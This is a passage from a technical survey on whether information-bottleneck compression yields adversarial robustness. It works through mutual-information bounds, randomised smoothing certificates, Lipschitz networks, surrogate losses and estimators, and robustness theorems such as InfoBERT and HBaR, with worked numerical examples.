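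The same calculation at other error rates shows the trade-off. The third column uses whichever of the two inequalities gives the lower limit.

| Error rate on ten balanced classes | Least possible I(X;Z), in nats | Limit on average distance if I(X;Z) is that low | Average distance that the accuracy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
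| 80% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The limit becomes small only when the classifier is wrong most of the time. Trained networks are also well above the floor. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit is 0.9995 at 7 nats, the lower end of the range for the most accurate MNIST models of Alemi and colleagues.

A small distance between p(z|x) and p(z), averaged over the data, would not guarantee robustness. An attack depends on the distance between p(z|x) and p(z|x+δ) for one input x and the perturbation δ the attacker chose.

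### Bounding the information for every input distribution

One way to avoid averaging over the data distribution is to limit the information for all input distributions at once. The channel capacity C of an encoder is the largest I(X;Z) that any distribution of inputs can produce. It depends only on p(z|x), so an input that never occurs in the data counts as much as any other.

A capacity limit gives a worst-case guarantee. If an encoder has capacity at most C nats and its input is one of any two inputs, each with probability 1/2, the code carries at most C nats of information about which one it was. The argument behind the leakage bound then shows that the total variation distance between the two inputs' code distributions is at most √(2C). For example, an encoder that flips a bit with probability 0.2 has a capacity of 0.193 nats, so the bound is 0.62, and the actual distance is 0.60. With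 a capacity of 0.02 nats, no change to the input, however large, can change the probability of any prediction by more than 0.2.

The drawback is that the limit applies to every pair of inputs, including pairs with different labels. With a capacity of 0.02 nats, nobody can use the representation to tell a given photograph of a cat from a given photograph of a dog more than 60% of the time. If the limit is strong enough to guarantee that the most probable prediction for one image survives any change to it, that prediction must be the same for every image, because a change can turn any image into any other.

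The lower bound from Fano's inequality also applies to the capacity, because the capacity is at least as large as the information on the actual data. A classifier with 5% error on ten balanced classes therefore needs a capacity of at least 1.99 nats. At that capacity the limit √(2C) guarantees nothing, because it already reaches 1 at 0.5 nats.

A robust classifier should make an image hard to distinguish from slightly altered copies of itself but easy to distinguish from images of other things. Any quantity that captures this has to take into account how far apart inputs are.

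Pensia and colleagues propose one such quantity, the Fisher information Φ of the code with respect to the input, which measures how quickly p(z|x) changes as x moves, averaged over the data. For a small perturbation δ of length ε, the KL divergence between the codes of x and x + δ is at most about ε²/2 times the Fisher information at x. This bound can be very loose in high dimensions. If the code is the input plus Gaussian noise, the bound is the true divergence multiplied by the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.

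They also prove that low Fisher information implies a bound on I(X;Z). So a representation that is insensitive to small changes in the input is compressed, but the examples above show that a compressed representation can still be sensitive to them.

The robustness guarantee covers the worst perturbation, but only on average over inputs. Call an input safe if no perturbation of length ε can change its prediction, and let its margin be the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely predictions. The share of safe inputs is at least the share with a margin above √η, minus roughly ε²Φ/η. For example, if 95% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, then η = 0.25, and if ε²Φ = 0.01, at least about 91% of inputs are safe. The bound leaves out higher-order terms that are small only when ε is small. Certifying an individual input against a perturbation of finite size requires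 the exact divergence.

### A certificate from the same inequality

The data processing inequality has a more general form that concerns two distributions instead of one. If P and Q are distributions over inputs, and the same function or noisy process turns each into a distribution over outputs, then

KL(output of P ‖ output of Q) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

Like the proof for mutual information, this proof expands the divergence between the joint distributions of input and output in two ways. One expansion gives KL(P‖Q), because the same process maps input to output in both distributions. The other gives the divergence between the outputs plus a non-negative term, so the divergence between the outputs is at most KL(P‖Q). Setting P = p(z|x) and Q = p(z) and averaging over x gives I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z).

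Randomised smoothing applies this form to two neighbouring inputs. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common prediction. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, and the attacker can add any perturbation δ with Euclidean length ‖δ‖ at most 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.25 can change one pixel value by about 64 of its 255 levels, or a hundred values by about 6 levels each.

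1. The noisy copies of the clean image follow a Gaussian centred on x, and those of the attacked image follow a Gaussian centred on x + δ. The KL divergence between the two is ‖δ‖²/2σ², which is at most 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125 nats.
2. The network sees only the noisy image, so by the data processing inequality the two distributions over its predictions differ by at most 0.125 nats.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, no prediction's probability can differ by more than √(0.125/2) = 0.25.

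If the network assigns 90% of the noisy copies to one class, that class keeps at least 65% under any such attack. It remains the most common prediction, because all the others together have at most 35%. The calculation involves one image and one perturbation and does not average over the data.

This works where a limit on I(X;Z) fails, for two reasons. First, the noisy image serves as the representation Z, so every learned part of the system comes after the noise. The attacker changes the input before the noise is added, but the defender knows exactly how much that change can alter the distribution of noisy images. Second, the divergence between two such distributions grows with the square of the distance between the original images. Two photographs a distance of 10 apart have a divergence of 200 nats, so they remain easy to tell apart after the noise is added, which a limit on capacity would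 not allow.

A variational bottleneck also adds Gaussian noise, but only after applying a learned function to the input. If the encoder has mean μ(x) and fixed noise of standard deviation s, the divergence between the codes for x and x+δ is ‖μ(x+δ) − μ(x)‖²/2s². The training penalty restrains μ only on average over the training data. Even a penalty of 7 nats on each image allows two means to be 7.5 standard deviations apart, and the penalty does not restrict μ on images outside the data. A limit L on how fast μ can change (a Lipschitz constant) would keep the divergence to at most L²‖δ‖²/2s² and so give a certificate like the one above, but the bottleneck objective contains no such limit.

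### Weights and certificates

The bound of 0.25 in the example holds for every setting of the network's weights. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove their version of the bound for any function from images to classes, deterministic or random, so it holds regardless of training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that current smoothing certificates depend on the classifier only through its class probabilities under noise, so they apply to any classifier without modification.

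The class probabilities do depend on the weights. If further training, with any loss terms, lowers the top class's probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the bound remains correct but no longer certifies the prediction at that distance. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a network that assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the wrong class has a certified wrong answer. The defender has to establish correctness separately.

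The certificate also applies only if the defender controls the noise. Someone who has the weights can run the network without the noise, so the certificate does not directly protect against harmful fine-tuning.

*CRFL* (2021) adds noise to the weights instead. It applies to federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data and one of them may try to plant a hidden trigger. The two Gaussians are then centred on the clean and the tampered weights, and the same reasoning limits how far the predictions can differ. The guarantee covers only tampering within a stated distance, and the defender must add the noise after the tampering. An attacker who fine-tunes a released model can move the weights any distance and need not add noise.

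### Tighter certificates

Pinsker's inequality is simple but gives a loose bound, and most of the research on certificates has tried to replace it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α, which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Between the two Gaussians, it equals α‖δ‖²/2σ². They calculate the smallest Rényi divergence at which the most likely class can change, then choose the α that certifies the largest distance. Using Laplace noise instead of Gaussian noise gives a certificate for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes.

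*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives certificates explicitly from the data processing inequality and extends them to several other divergences. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) goes further and allows arbitrary noise distributions. An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average, under Q, of a convex function of the ratio p/q. The KL divergence and the total variation distance are examples. According to *CRFL*, this method considers every distribution within a given f-divergence of the distribution of the clean input with noise added, and finds the worst one by convex optimisation. The certificate is always valid, but it may be smaller than necessary because the set may include distributions that no real perturbation could produce.

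Cohen and colleagues instead show that, among all classifiers that assign a class probability p at x, the most fragile for a given δ is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It assigns the class a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) at x + δ, where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. In the running example this is 0.78, compared with 0.65 from Pinsker's inequality. No larger certificate is possible from the class probabilities alone, because the linear classifier changes its prediction just beyond the certified distance.

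The table applies each method to the running example, with σ = 0.5, a top class at 0.90 and a single alternative at 0.10. The certified radius is the length of the longest perturbation that provably leaves the prediction unchanged.

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| KL divergence with Pinsker's inequality | 0.400 |
| KL divergence, solved exactly for two classes | 0.505 |
| Rényi divergence with the best α (Li and colleagues) | 0.516 |
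| Total variation distance between the two Gaussians | 0.524 |
| Worst-case classifier (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.641 |

The tightest method, from Cohen and colleagues, is hard to extend to other settings. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) explains that the method depends on the ratio between the two noise distributions, which is manageable only for simple noise and simple attacks, so each new kind of noise or attacker needs a new derivation by hand. To cover attackers who tamper with the training data, the paper instead uses f-divergences, from which a program can construct the certificate automatically.

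### Current limits

Smoothing lowers accuracy because the network has to classify very noisy images. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) uses the Rényi divergence to prove guarantees for a broad family of noise distributions, and reports the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as the noise increases. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy images and tested them on ImageNet, a data set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified at that radius on 49% of images, and correct on 67% without an attack. For the best classifier at a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

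The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can calculate exactly how often a large network assigns noisy copies to a class. The defender has to estimate this from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on their hardware. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the method abstained on 12% of images at a noise level of 0.25. An attacker can force the system to abstain even inside the certified radius by choosing a perturbation that leaves the top two classes almost tied.

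The restriction on the kind of perturbation is more serious. Gaussian smoothing gives a guarantee for perturbations δ of limited Euclidean length, but many attackers face a limit on the change to each pixel value, such as 8/255. On a small photograph with 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. If the top class has probability 0.99, the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies a radius of 2.33σ, so the defender needs σ of about 0.75. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the length is 12.2 and σ has to be about 5.2, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Larger images can tolerate somewhat more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but far less than this. Hayes proves a general version of this problem, which he calls a curse of dimensionality. As the measure of perturbation size moves from Euclidean length towards the largest change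 in any single value, the radius that smoothing can certify shrinks towards zero.

Language is harder still, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and a small Euclidean distance between prompts has no obvious meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both an image and a text prompt, but only against changes to the image. According to its discussion of limitations, a general, meaningful certificate for text will need new concepts and algorithms.

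Lipschitz networks give a deterministic guarantee without sampling or noise. If the sign of a network's score f(x) decides between two classes, and the score changes by at most K times the distance the input moves, then the prediction is safe within a radius of |f(x)|/K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose layers preserve or shrink distances, so that K = 1. These networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they improve the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

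A Lipschitz certificate depends on the weight matrices staying orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths, whereas a smoothing certificate holds for any weights. Hu and colleagues keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training with a special update rule. Further training with an ordinary update rule can break orthogonality, and the certified radius may then no longer hold.

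## What is a network minimising when it is trained this way?

Almost no network minimises I(X;Z) itself. In an ordinary network the quantity is infinite or has no useful gradient, so researchers minimise a computable surrogate instead. Some surrogates are upper bounds on I(X;Z), so a low value proves that the representation holds little information about the input. Others can reach zero even when the representation holds a perfect copy of the input.

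### Infinite or flat

Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a deterministic network, assuming that at least part of the input distribution is continuous. Their theorem covers smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, and also the leaky ReLU. For example, suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Z = X/2. Each further decimal place of Z adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of information about X, and Z has infinitely many decimal places, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

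The ordinary ReLU is an exception because it outputs zero for every negative input, so it can map a whole region of inputs to one code. Digital images are also discrete, so a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per value holds at most 3,072 × ln 256, or about 17,000 nats.

Even when I(X;Z) is finite, gradient descent can fail to reduce it. On a training set of N distinct images, I(X;Z) equals ln N, or 11.0 nats for 60,000 images, as long as no two images share a code. A small change to the weights moves every code slightly but usually merges none, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

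Amjad and Geiger list several remedies, including adding noise to Z and replacing the mutual information terms with better-behaved losses. They also warn that when I(X;Z) is infinite, an estimate of it reflects the estimator and the data set more than the network.

### When the input determines the label

Even a network that could compute I(X;Z) would face a problem with the standard objective. In most classification data sets each image appears once, with one label, so the label is a function of the image. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the objective then has the same best solution at almost every setting. They put the weight β on compression and maximise

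I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), with β between 0 and 1.

Because I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), the objective is at most (1 − β) I(Z;Y), which is at most (1 − β) H(Y). The code Z = Y reaches this limit for every β, so it stays optimal as β rises from 0.01 to 0.99. At β = 1, every code with I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) is also optimal, including a constant.

Some of the tied codes are of little use. Suppose an encoder for ten equally common digits compresses its input by outputting the correct digit but replacing it with a blank at random half the time. The code's information about the input and its information about the label both equal 1.15 nats, and no code with that much information about the input can have more about the label.

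Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a noisy two-neuron bottleneck. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code with about 8 nats, ten tight clusters with one digit each, and a single cluster that carried no information. The collapse to a single cluster came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the predicted 1, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation. In theory, squaring the compression term solves the problem because each β then selects one point on the trade-off. In their experiment, the squared term gave ten, six, three or one clusters as β rose, but the groupings were arbitrary. One run put eight digits together and left 1 and 7 on their own, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

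The result also holds approximately when the label is slightly noisy. It implies that adjusting β is a poor way to control robustness, because in theory any value strictly between 0 and 1 already removes everything except the label, and raising β beyond that range only removes the label. In the earlier digit example, the code that gave the correct digit on every data image and the wrong one everywhere else was optimal in this sense.

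### What the variational penalty measures

The KL penalty of Alemi and colleagues compares each p(z|x) with a fixed reference distribution r(z). The gap between this penalty and I(X;Z) has an exact form. For one input x and one code z,

log(p(z|x)/r(z)) = log(p(z|x)/p(z)) + log(p(z)/r(z)).

Now average over the inputs and over the codes that the encoder draws for each. The first term on the right becomes I(X;Z). The second depends only on z, and z has the overall distribution p(z), so it becomes a KL divergence:

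E_x KL(p(z|x) || r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) || r(z)).

The penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the last term is the gap between them. A low penalty therefore implies low mutual information on the data used for the average, but a high penalty need not mean high mutual information. For example, an encoder that ignores its input and draws Z from a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1 has a penalty of 4.5 nats but carries no information.

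*ELBO surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) measured the two parts separately in variational autoencoders. These networks turn an image into a noisy code and then reconstruct the image from it, and their loss includes the same KL penalty. All figures are for MNIST, in nats.

| Size of the code | Average KL penalty | Mutual information | KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
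| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

Mutual information here measures how much the code reveals about which of the 60,000 training images produced it, so it cannot exceed 11.0 nats (15.9 bits). The larger codes almost reached that limit. Between 10 and 20 dimensions, the penalty rose while the mutual information fell slightly. The same limit applies to a bottleneck classifier trained on those images. If its penalty were 100 bits, the upper end of the range that Alemi and colleagues found best, at least 84 of those bits would be mismatch between p(z) and r(z).

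The penalty used in place of I(X;Z) favours codes that sit compactly around the origin, so recoding Z reversibly changes the penalty but not I(X;Z). Amjad and Geiger argue that the reported successes of bottleneck training come from such differences between the penalty and I(X;Z), not from the information bottleneck principle. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter bound on the whole objective, but it tightens only the label term and keeps the same penalty on I(X;Z).

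### Matching only the overall distribution

Some methods drop the per-input comparison and push only the overall distribution p(z) towards noise. A common tool is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions p and q through a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two points are:

MMD²(p, q) = E k(z,z′) − 2 E k(z,w) + E k(w,w′),

where z and z′ are independent draws from p, and w and w′ from q. For a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Representation Noising, the defence against harmful fine-tuning discussed later, uses an MMD loss of this kind.

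Such a loss keeps a version of the KL(p(z) || r(z)) term in the identity above and drops I(X;Z). Suppose X is a standard Gaussian scalar and the encoder outputs Z = √(1 − s²) X + s ε, where ε is independent standard Gaussian noise. Then Z is standard Gaussian for every s between 0 and 1.

| Noise level s | I(X;Z), in nats | Variational penalty, in nats | MMD between Z and Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
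| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

When s = 0, Z = X, so the code keeps all the information in the input even though its distribution matches the noise perfectly. The loss can even rank codes in the wrong order, because an encoder that ignores its input and draws from a Gaussian centred on 3 has a positive MMD and so scores worse than Z = X.

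Autoencoder researchers introduced this kind of matching in order to keep information. With a very flexible decoder, a variational autoencoder can ignore its code, since sending every image to the same distribution makes the KL penalty zero. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, added a reward of weight α for mutual information. Their loss is equivalent to

reconstruction error + (1 − α) E_x KL(p(z|x) || r(z)) + (α + λ − 1) KL(p(z) || r(z)),

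where λ is the weight on matching the overall distribution. At α = 1 the per-input penalty disappears and only the matching term remains, which they compute with MMD. Removing the per-input penalty is therefore the same as cancelling the pressure to forget.

In their MNIST experiment, the standard loss with a flexible decoder produced codes that matched the Gaussian almost perfectly but held almost no information about the image, and a classifier trained on them did no better than guessing. The MMD version also pushed its codes toward a Gaussian, but a classifier trained on them did about as well as one trained on the codes of an unregularised autoencoder, once the code was large enough.

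For a network with a fixed amount of noise, matching a Gaussian can raise I(X;Z). Up to a constant, KL(p(z) || N(0,I)) equals −H(Z) + ½ E‖Z‖², so minimising it raises the entropy of Z. Marouani, Bartosh and Naesseth (2026) use this in *Contrastive Latent Representation Learning with Denoising Score Matching* to increase mutual information. With independent noise of fixed size, I(X;Z) is H(Z) minus the entropy of the noise, so the Gaussian code is the most informative one for a given average squared length. A code of 256 values that matches the standard Gaussian perfectly, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each value, carries 256 × 2.3, or about 590 nats.

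Recent self-supervised methods rely on the same effect. *LeJEPA* (2025) trains a network to predict the representation of one view of an image from another. To stop all inputs from collapsing to one code, it uses a matching loss called SIGReg, which compares random one-dimensional projections of Z with a Gaussian. Matching a Gaussian does not guarantee that the codes carry useful information either. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) constructs a case in which the SIGReg penalty vanishes while the mutual information between the codes of a context and its continuation goes to zero.

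A low matching loss may not mean that the codes match the target distribution. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) finds that SIGReg can be small when the codes are far from an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Marouani and colleagues explain that most one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional distribution look nearly Gaussian anyway, so the number of projections needed to detect a mismatch can grow exponentially with the dimension.

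### Entropy and length penalties

Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, propose a simpler surrogate that does bound the information. They add Gaussian noise to the representation and penalise its average squared length. If Z has K values and the noise has variance v in each, then

I(X;Z) ≤ (K/2) ln(E‖Z‖² / (K v)).

The bound holds because the entropy of Z is at most that of a Gaussian with the same average squared length, and its entropy given the input is at least that of the noise. If Z has ten values and an average squared length of 12, and the noise in each value has variance 1, I(X;Z) is at most 0.91 nats.

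The noise is essential because without it, a network can divide Z by 1,000 and multiply by 1,000 in the next layer, which shrinks the penalty a millionfold without changing the output. Kirsch and colleagues showed the same effect with an entropy penalty in a toy experiment. They kept lowering the entropy of a noise-free representation without affecting the training error, until floating-point rounding became a problem.

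### Measuring dependence with kernels

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) does involve the input. It is the squared MMD between the joint distribution p(x,z) and the product p(x)p(z), which equals the joint distribution when X and Z are independent. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent. It also stays finite for deterministic networks.

If the kernels never exceed 1, the MMD is at most twice the total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality then gives HSIC ≤ 2 I(X;Z). Low mutual information therefore implies low HSIC, but a defender needs low HSIC to imply low mutual information, and it does not. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, and let Z be one decimal digit of X, with a kernel that equals 1 for identical digits and 0 otherwise. HSIC is about 0.07 if Z is the first digit and less than one ten-millionth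 if Z is the fourth, although I(X;Z) is 2.30 nats in both cases. The kernel on X is too wide to detect dependence on the fine detail that many adversarial perturbations change.

### Estimating mutual information from samples

Neural estimators such as MINE use the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For any bounded function f that scores pairs of inputs and codes,

I(X;Z) ≥ E f(x,z) − ln E e^f(x,z̃),

where z is the code of x and z̃ is the code of an unrelated input. MINE trains a network f to make the right-hand side as large as possible. This suits a researcher who wants to increase mutual information, because raising a lower bound raises the guaranteed amount. For compression the inequality points the wrong way. A low value may mean that Z holds little, or that f has failed to find what Z holds, and an encoder trained against f can learn to hide information from that particular f.

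The estimate is also unreliable for large values, because the second expectation can depend on pairs so rare that a sample never includes them. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that this problem affects every estimator. If a method computes a number from N samples that, for every distribution, stays below the true mutual information with 99% probability, then that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 96%. For 60,000 samples the limit is 27 nats, and guaranteeing 100 nats would require about 4 × 10²⁰ samples. The proof relies on the fact that a sample with no repeated values looks much the same whether the underlying list of values is enormous or only moderately longer than N². They also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

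Their theorem limits proofs that mutual information is high, and proving from samples that it is low is no easier. An encoder might ignore its input except on one photograph in 10,000, which it copies. If each photograph carries 17,000 nats, the copies could add 1.7 nats to I(X;Z), yet a sample of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none of the ones it copies. The variational penalty, averaged over the same sample, would then miss them too.

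Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE use a scoring function to pick the true partner of an input from K candidates. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows that the estimate cannot exceed ln K for any scoring function, which is about 5.5 nats for 256 candidates. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true mutual information for natural images probably exceeds such limits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives the contrastive bound from an identity that mirrors the one for the variational penalty. Comparing each p(z|x) with the average over a small batch, instead of with a fixed r(z), gives I(X;Z) minus a KL term, and so a lower bound.

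McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(Z) and H(Z|X) separately and subtracting. Their estimator handles large values better in experiments, but because it subtracts one upper bound from another, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

| Surrogate | Relation to I(X;Z) | Does a low value imply low I(X;Z)? |
|---|---|---|
| Variational penalty (Alemi and colleagues) | Equals I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) | Yes, on the data averaged over |
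| Squared length or entropy of a noisy code (Kirsch and colleagues) | Gives an upper bound for a fixed noise level | Yes, but not without noise |
| MMD between Z and noise (Zhao and colleagues) | Omits I(X;Z) | No, even at zero |
| SIGReg (*LeJEPA*) | Omits I(X;Z) | No, even at zero |
| HSIC between X and Z | At most 2 I(X;Z) for kernels bounded by 1 | Only at exactly zero |
| Donsker–Varadhan estimate (MINE) | Lower bound, before sampling error | No |
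| InfoNCE | Lower bound of at most ln K | No |
| Difference of entropies (McAllester and Stratos) | Neither bound | Not guaranteed |

Both positive answers apply to a single noisy draw of Z. Further draws reveal more, as when the earlier encoder sent the same bit 100 times. In the Gaussian example with s = 0.6, one draw carries 0.51 nats about X, while 12 draws, the number Alemi and colleagues sometimes averaged over, carry 1.55 nats. Anyone who can run the encoder without its noise gets 0.8X and can recover X exactly.

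## Which theorems tie input information to robustness, and what do they assume?

Of the several published theorems that connect input information to robustness, the firmest involves no attacker and concerns performance on new data from the training distribution. The theorems that cover an attacker are mostly too loose to rule anything out, or they depend on something other than I(X;Z), such as how quickly the representation changes as the input changes.

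### Generalisation without an attacker

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, bound the generalisation gap. This is the difference between a network's average loss on new data and its average loss on its n training examples. Without constants and logarithmic factors, their bound for one hidden layer is

√( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n ),

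where S is the training set. The first term is the input information that Z still holds once the label is known, the same quantity that limits nuisance information. The second is how much the trained encoder reveals about the particular examples in S. The theorem holds with high probability over the choice of training set. It assumes that the loss is bounded, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as there are on a digital computer.

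The second term is necessary because a network can memorise its training set and still have a highly compressed representation. Suppose an encoder stores a training set of 60,000 digit images. It outputs the correct digit for each stored image and a blank for any other, and the decoder reads a blank as 0. The training error is zero, and the error on new images is about 90%. Yet I(X;Z) is close to zero, because almost every image the data distribution can produce gives a blank. Storing the training set makes I(encoder;S) far larger than n, so the bound correctly allows a gap of any size.

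Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that compression alone controls the generalisation gap, but Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample for encoders that learn from the same training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a stronger form of the conjecture for the case where it can hold, when the encoder is fixed in advance or trained on separate data. The second term of their bound then disappears. The conjectured bound grows with 2 to the power of I(X;Z) in bits, while theirs grows with the square root of I(X;Z|Y). For a code with 20 bits and 60,000 examples, the conjectured bound is about 3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The new bound is about 0.016, again without constants.

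When the encoder does learn from S, the second term usually decides whether the bound is useful. With 60,000 examples and a code that carries 4.7 nats of information beyond the label, the first term alone gives 0.009. If the encoder also holds 600 nats about its training set, the bound rises to 0.1, and at one nat per example it reaches 1. These figures leave out the constants, so they show only the scale. In the paper's experiments, estimates of the main terms predicted the measured gap well across a range of architectures. The paper describes compression as one way to control generalisation error, but not the only or a necessary one.

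The theorem does not apply to perturbed inputs, because an attacker changes the distribution. The digit classifier described earlier is right on every image the data can produce and wrong on every other image, so it has a generalisation gap of zero but fails under every attack.

### Label information under word substitutions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, address attackers who replace words in a sentence with similar ones, so that a person would give the new sentence the same label but the model does not. Z is the list of word vectors produced by the embedding layer of BERT, a pre-trained language model, and Z′ is the list for the rewritten sentence X′. The theorem bounds |I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z′)|, the change in label information. It assumes a deterministic encoder and a finite number M of possible codes. The argument has three steps:

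1. I(Y;Z) equals H(Z) − H(Z|Y), so the change is at most |H(Z) − H(Z′)| + |H(Z|Y) − H(Z′|Y)|.
2. They bound the first part by ln C, where C is the largest number of allowed rewrites of any one sentence.
3. They bound the second part by how much the probability of each code varies between sentences, and use a form of Pinsker's inequality to turn this into mutual information. The result is a term B × M^(3/4) × I(X;Z)^(1/4), plus a matching term for the attacked sentences. B is about 4.7 divided by the probability of the rarest sentence. A final step replaces I(X;Z) with a sum over single words.

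With realistic numbers this bound is vacuous. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. There are three labels, so the change in label information can never exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If a sentence has ten words and each has five allowed versions, ln C is 10 ln 5, or 16.1 nats, so the first part of the bound alone is about 15 times too large. The second part is much larger. With 10,000 equally likely sentences, B is about 47,000, and even the most compressed code that still identifies the label, with M = 3 and I(X;Z) = 1.10, gives 47,000 × 3^(3/4) × 1.10^(1/4), or about 110,000 nats.

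The printed bound contains one more term, with the constant B ln(1/B). B is always greater than 1, so this constant is negative. In the example, the term would put the upper limit hundreds of thousands of nats below zero, but an absolute value can't be negative. Dropping the term leaves a valid bound, because what remains is weaker than a bound that follows directly from the data processing inequality. Since I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z′) ≤ I(X′;Z′), the change |I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z′)| can't exceed the larger of I(X;Z) and I(X′;Z′). This simpler bound needs no constants and doesn't assume a finite set of codes.

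The simpler bound also shows that compression shrinks the change because a representation with little label information can lose only a little. For any representation that determines the label, the bound is still at least 1.10 nats, which is too large to exclude any possible change.

Zero change in label information would not make the model robust either. If an attack makes every code correspond to the next digit up, as in the earlier digit example, the codes keep all their label information but the classifier is always wrong. The proof also assumes that the attacker picks at random among the allowed rewrites, so, like probabilistic robustness, it does not cover an attacker who searches among them.

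The training penalty differs from the quantity in the theorem. With a deterministic embedding layer, I(X_i;Z_i) stays at the entropy of the i-th word as the vectors change, unless two words share a vector. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each code as a Gaussian centred on the word's vector and minimise an upper bound on mutual information under that assumption. This pulls the vectors of different words closer together. The theorem does not establish whether that helps against real attacks, so it has to be tested experimentally.

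### A kernel bound on the change in output

*Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much a network's output changes when its input changes, which is closer to what a defender cares about. Its method, HBaR, keeps the usual classification loss and adds two terms at every layer. One penalises HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, between the input and the representation, and the other rewards HSIC between the label and the representation. The theorems cover networks with a single output score, as in two-class problems.

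Wang and colleagues' first theorem shows that HSIC(X,Z) at any layer is at least a constant times the variance of the score, so a low HSIC forces the score to be nearly constant. A classifier that correctly outputs 0 or 1 for two equally common classes has a score variance of 0.25, so an accurate network cannot push HSIC below a quarter of that constant. They give this as a reason for including the label term.

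The second theorem also assumes that the input is Gaussian, with d independent values of standard deviation σ. For an attacker who can change each value by at most r, it gives

average of |h(X+δ) − h(X)| ≤ K × (d r/σ) × HSIC(X,Z) + smaller terms,

where h is the score. K combines limits on the size of the functions involved with a factor that grows without limit as r shrinks. The proof uses a known link between HSIC and the largest covariance between functions of X and functions of Z. It then applies Stein's lemma, which relates the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it to the function's average slope.

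The bound is hard to use at realistic sizes. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, with r = 8/255 and σ = 0.25, the factor d r/σ is about 385. Even with K = 1, HSIC would have to be below 0.0003 for the bound to keep the average change in score under 0.1. The "smaller terms" are negligible only as r approaches zero, and the theorem does not bound them at r = 8/255.

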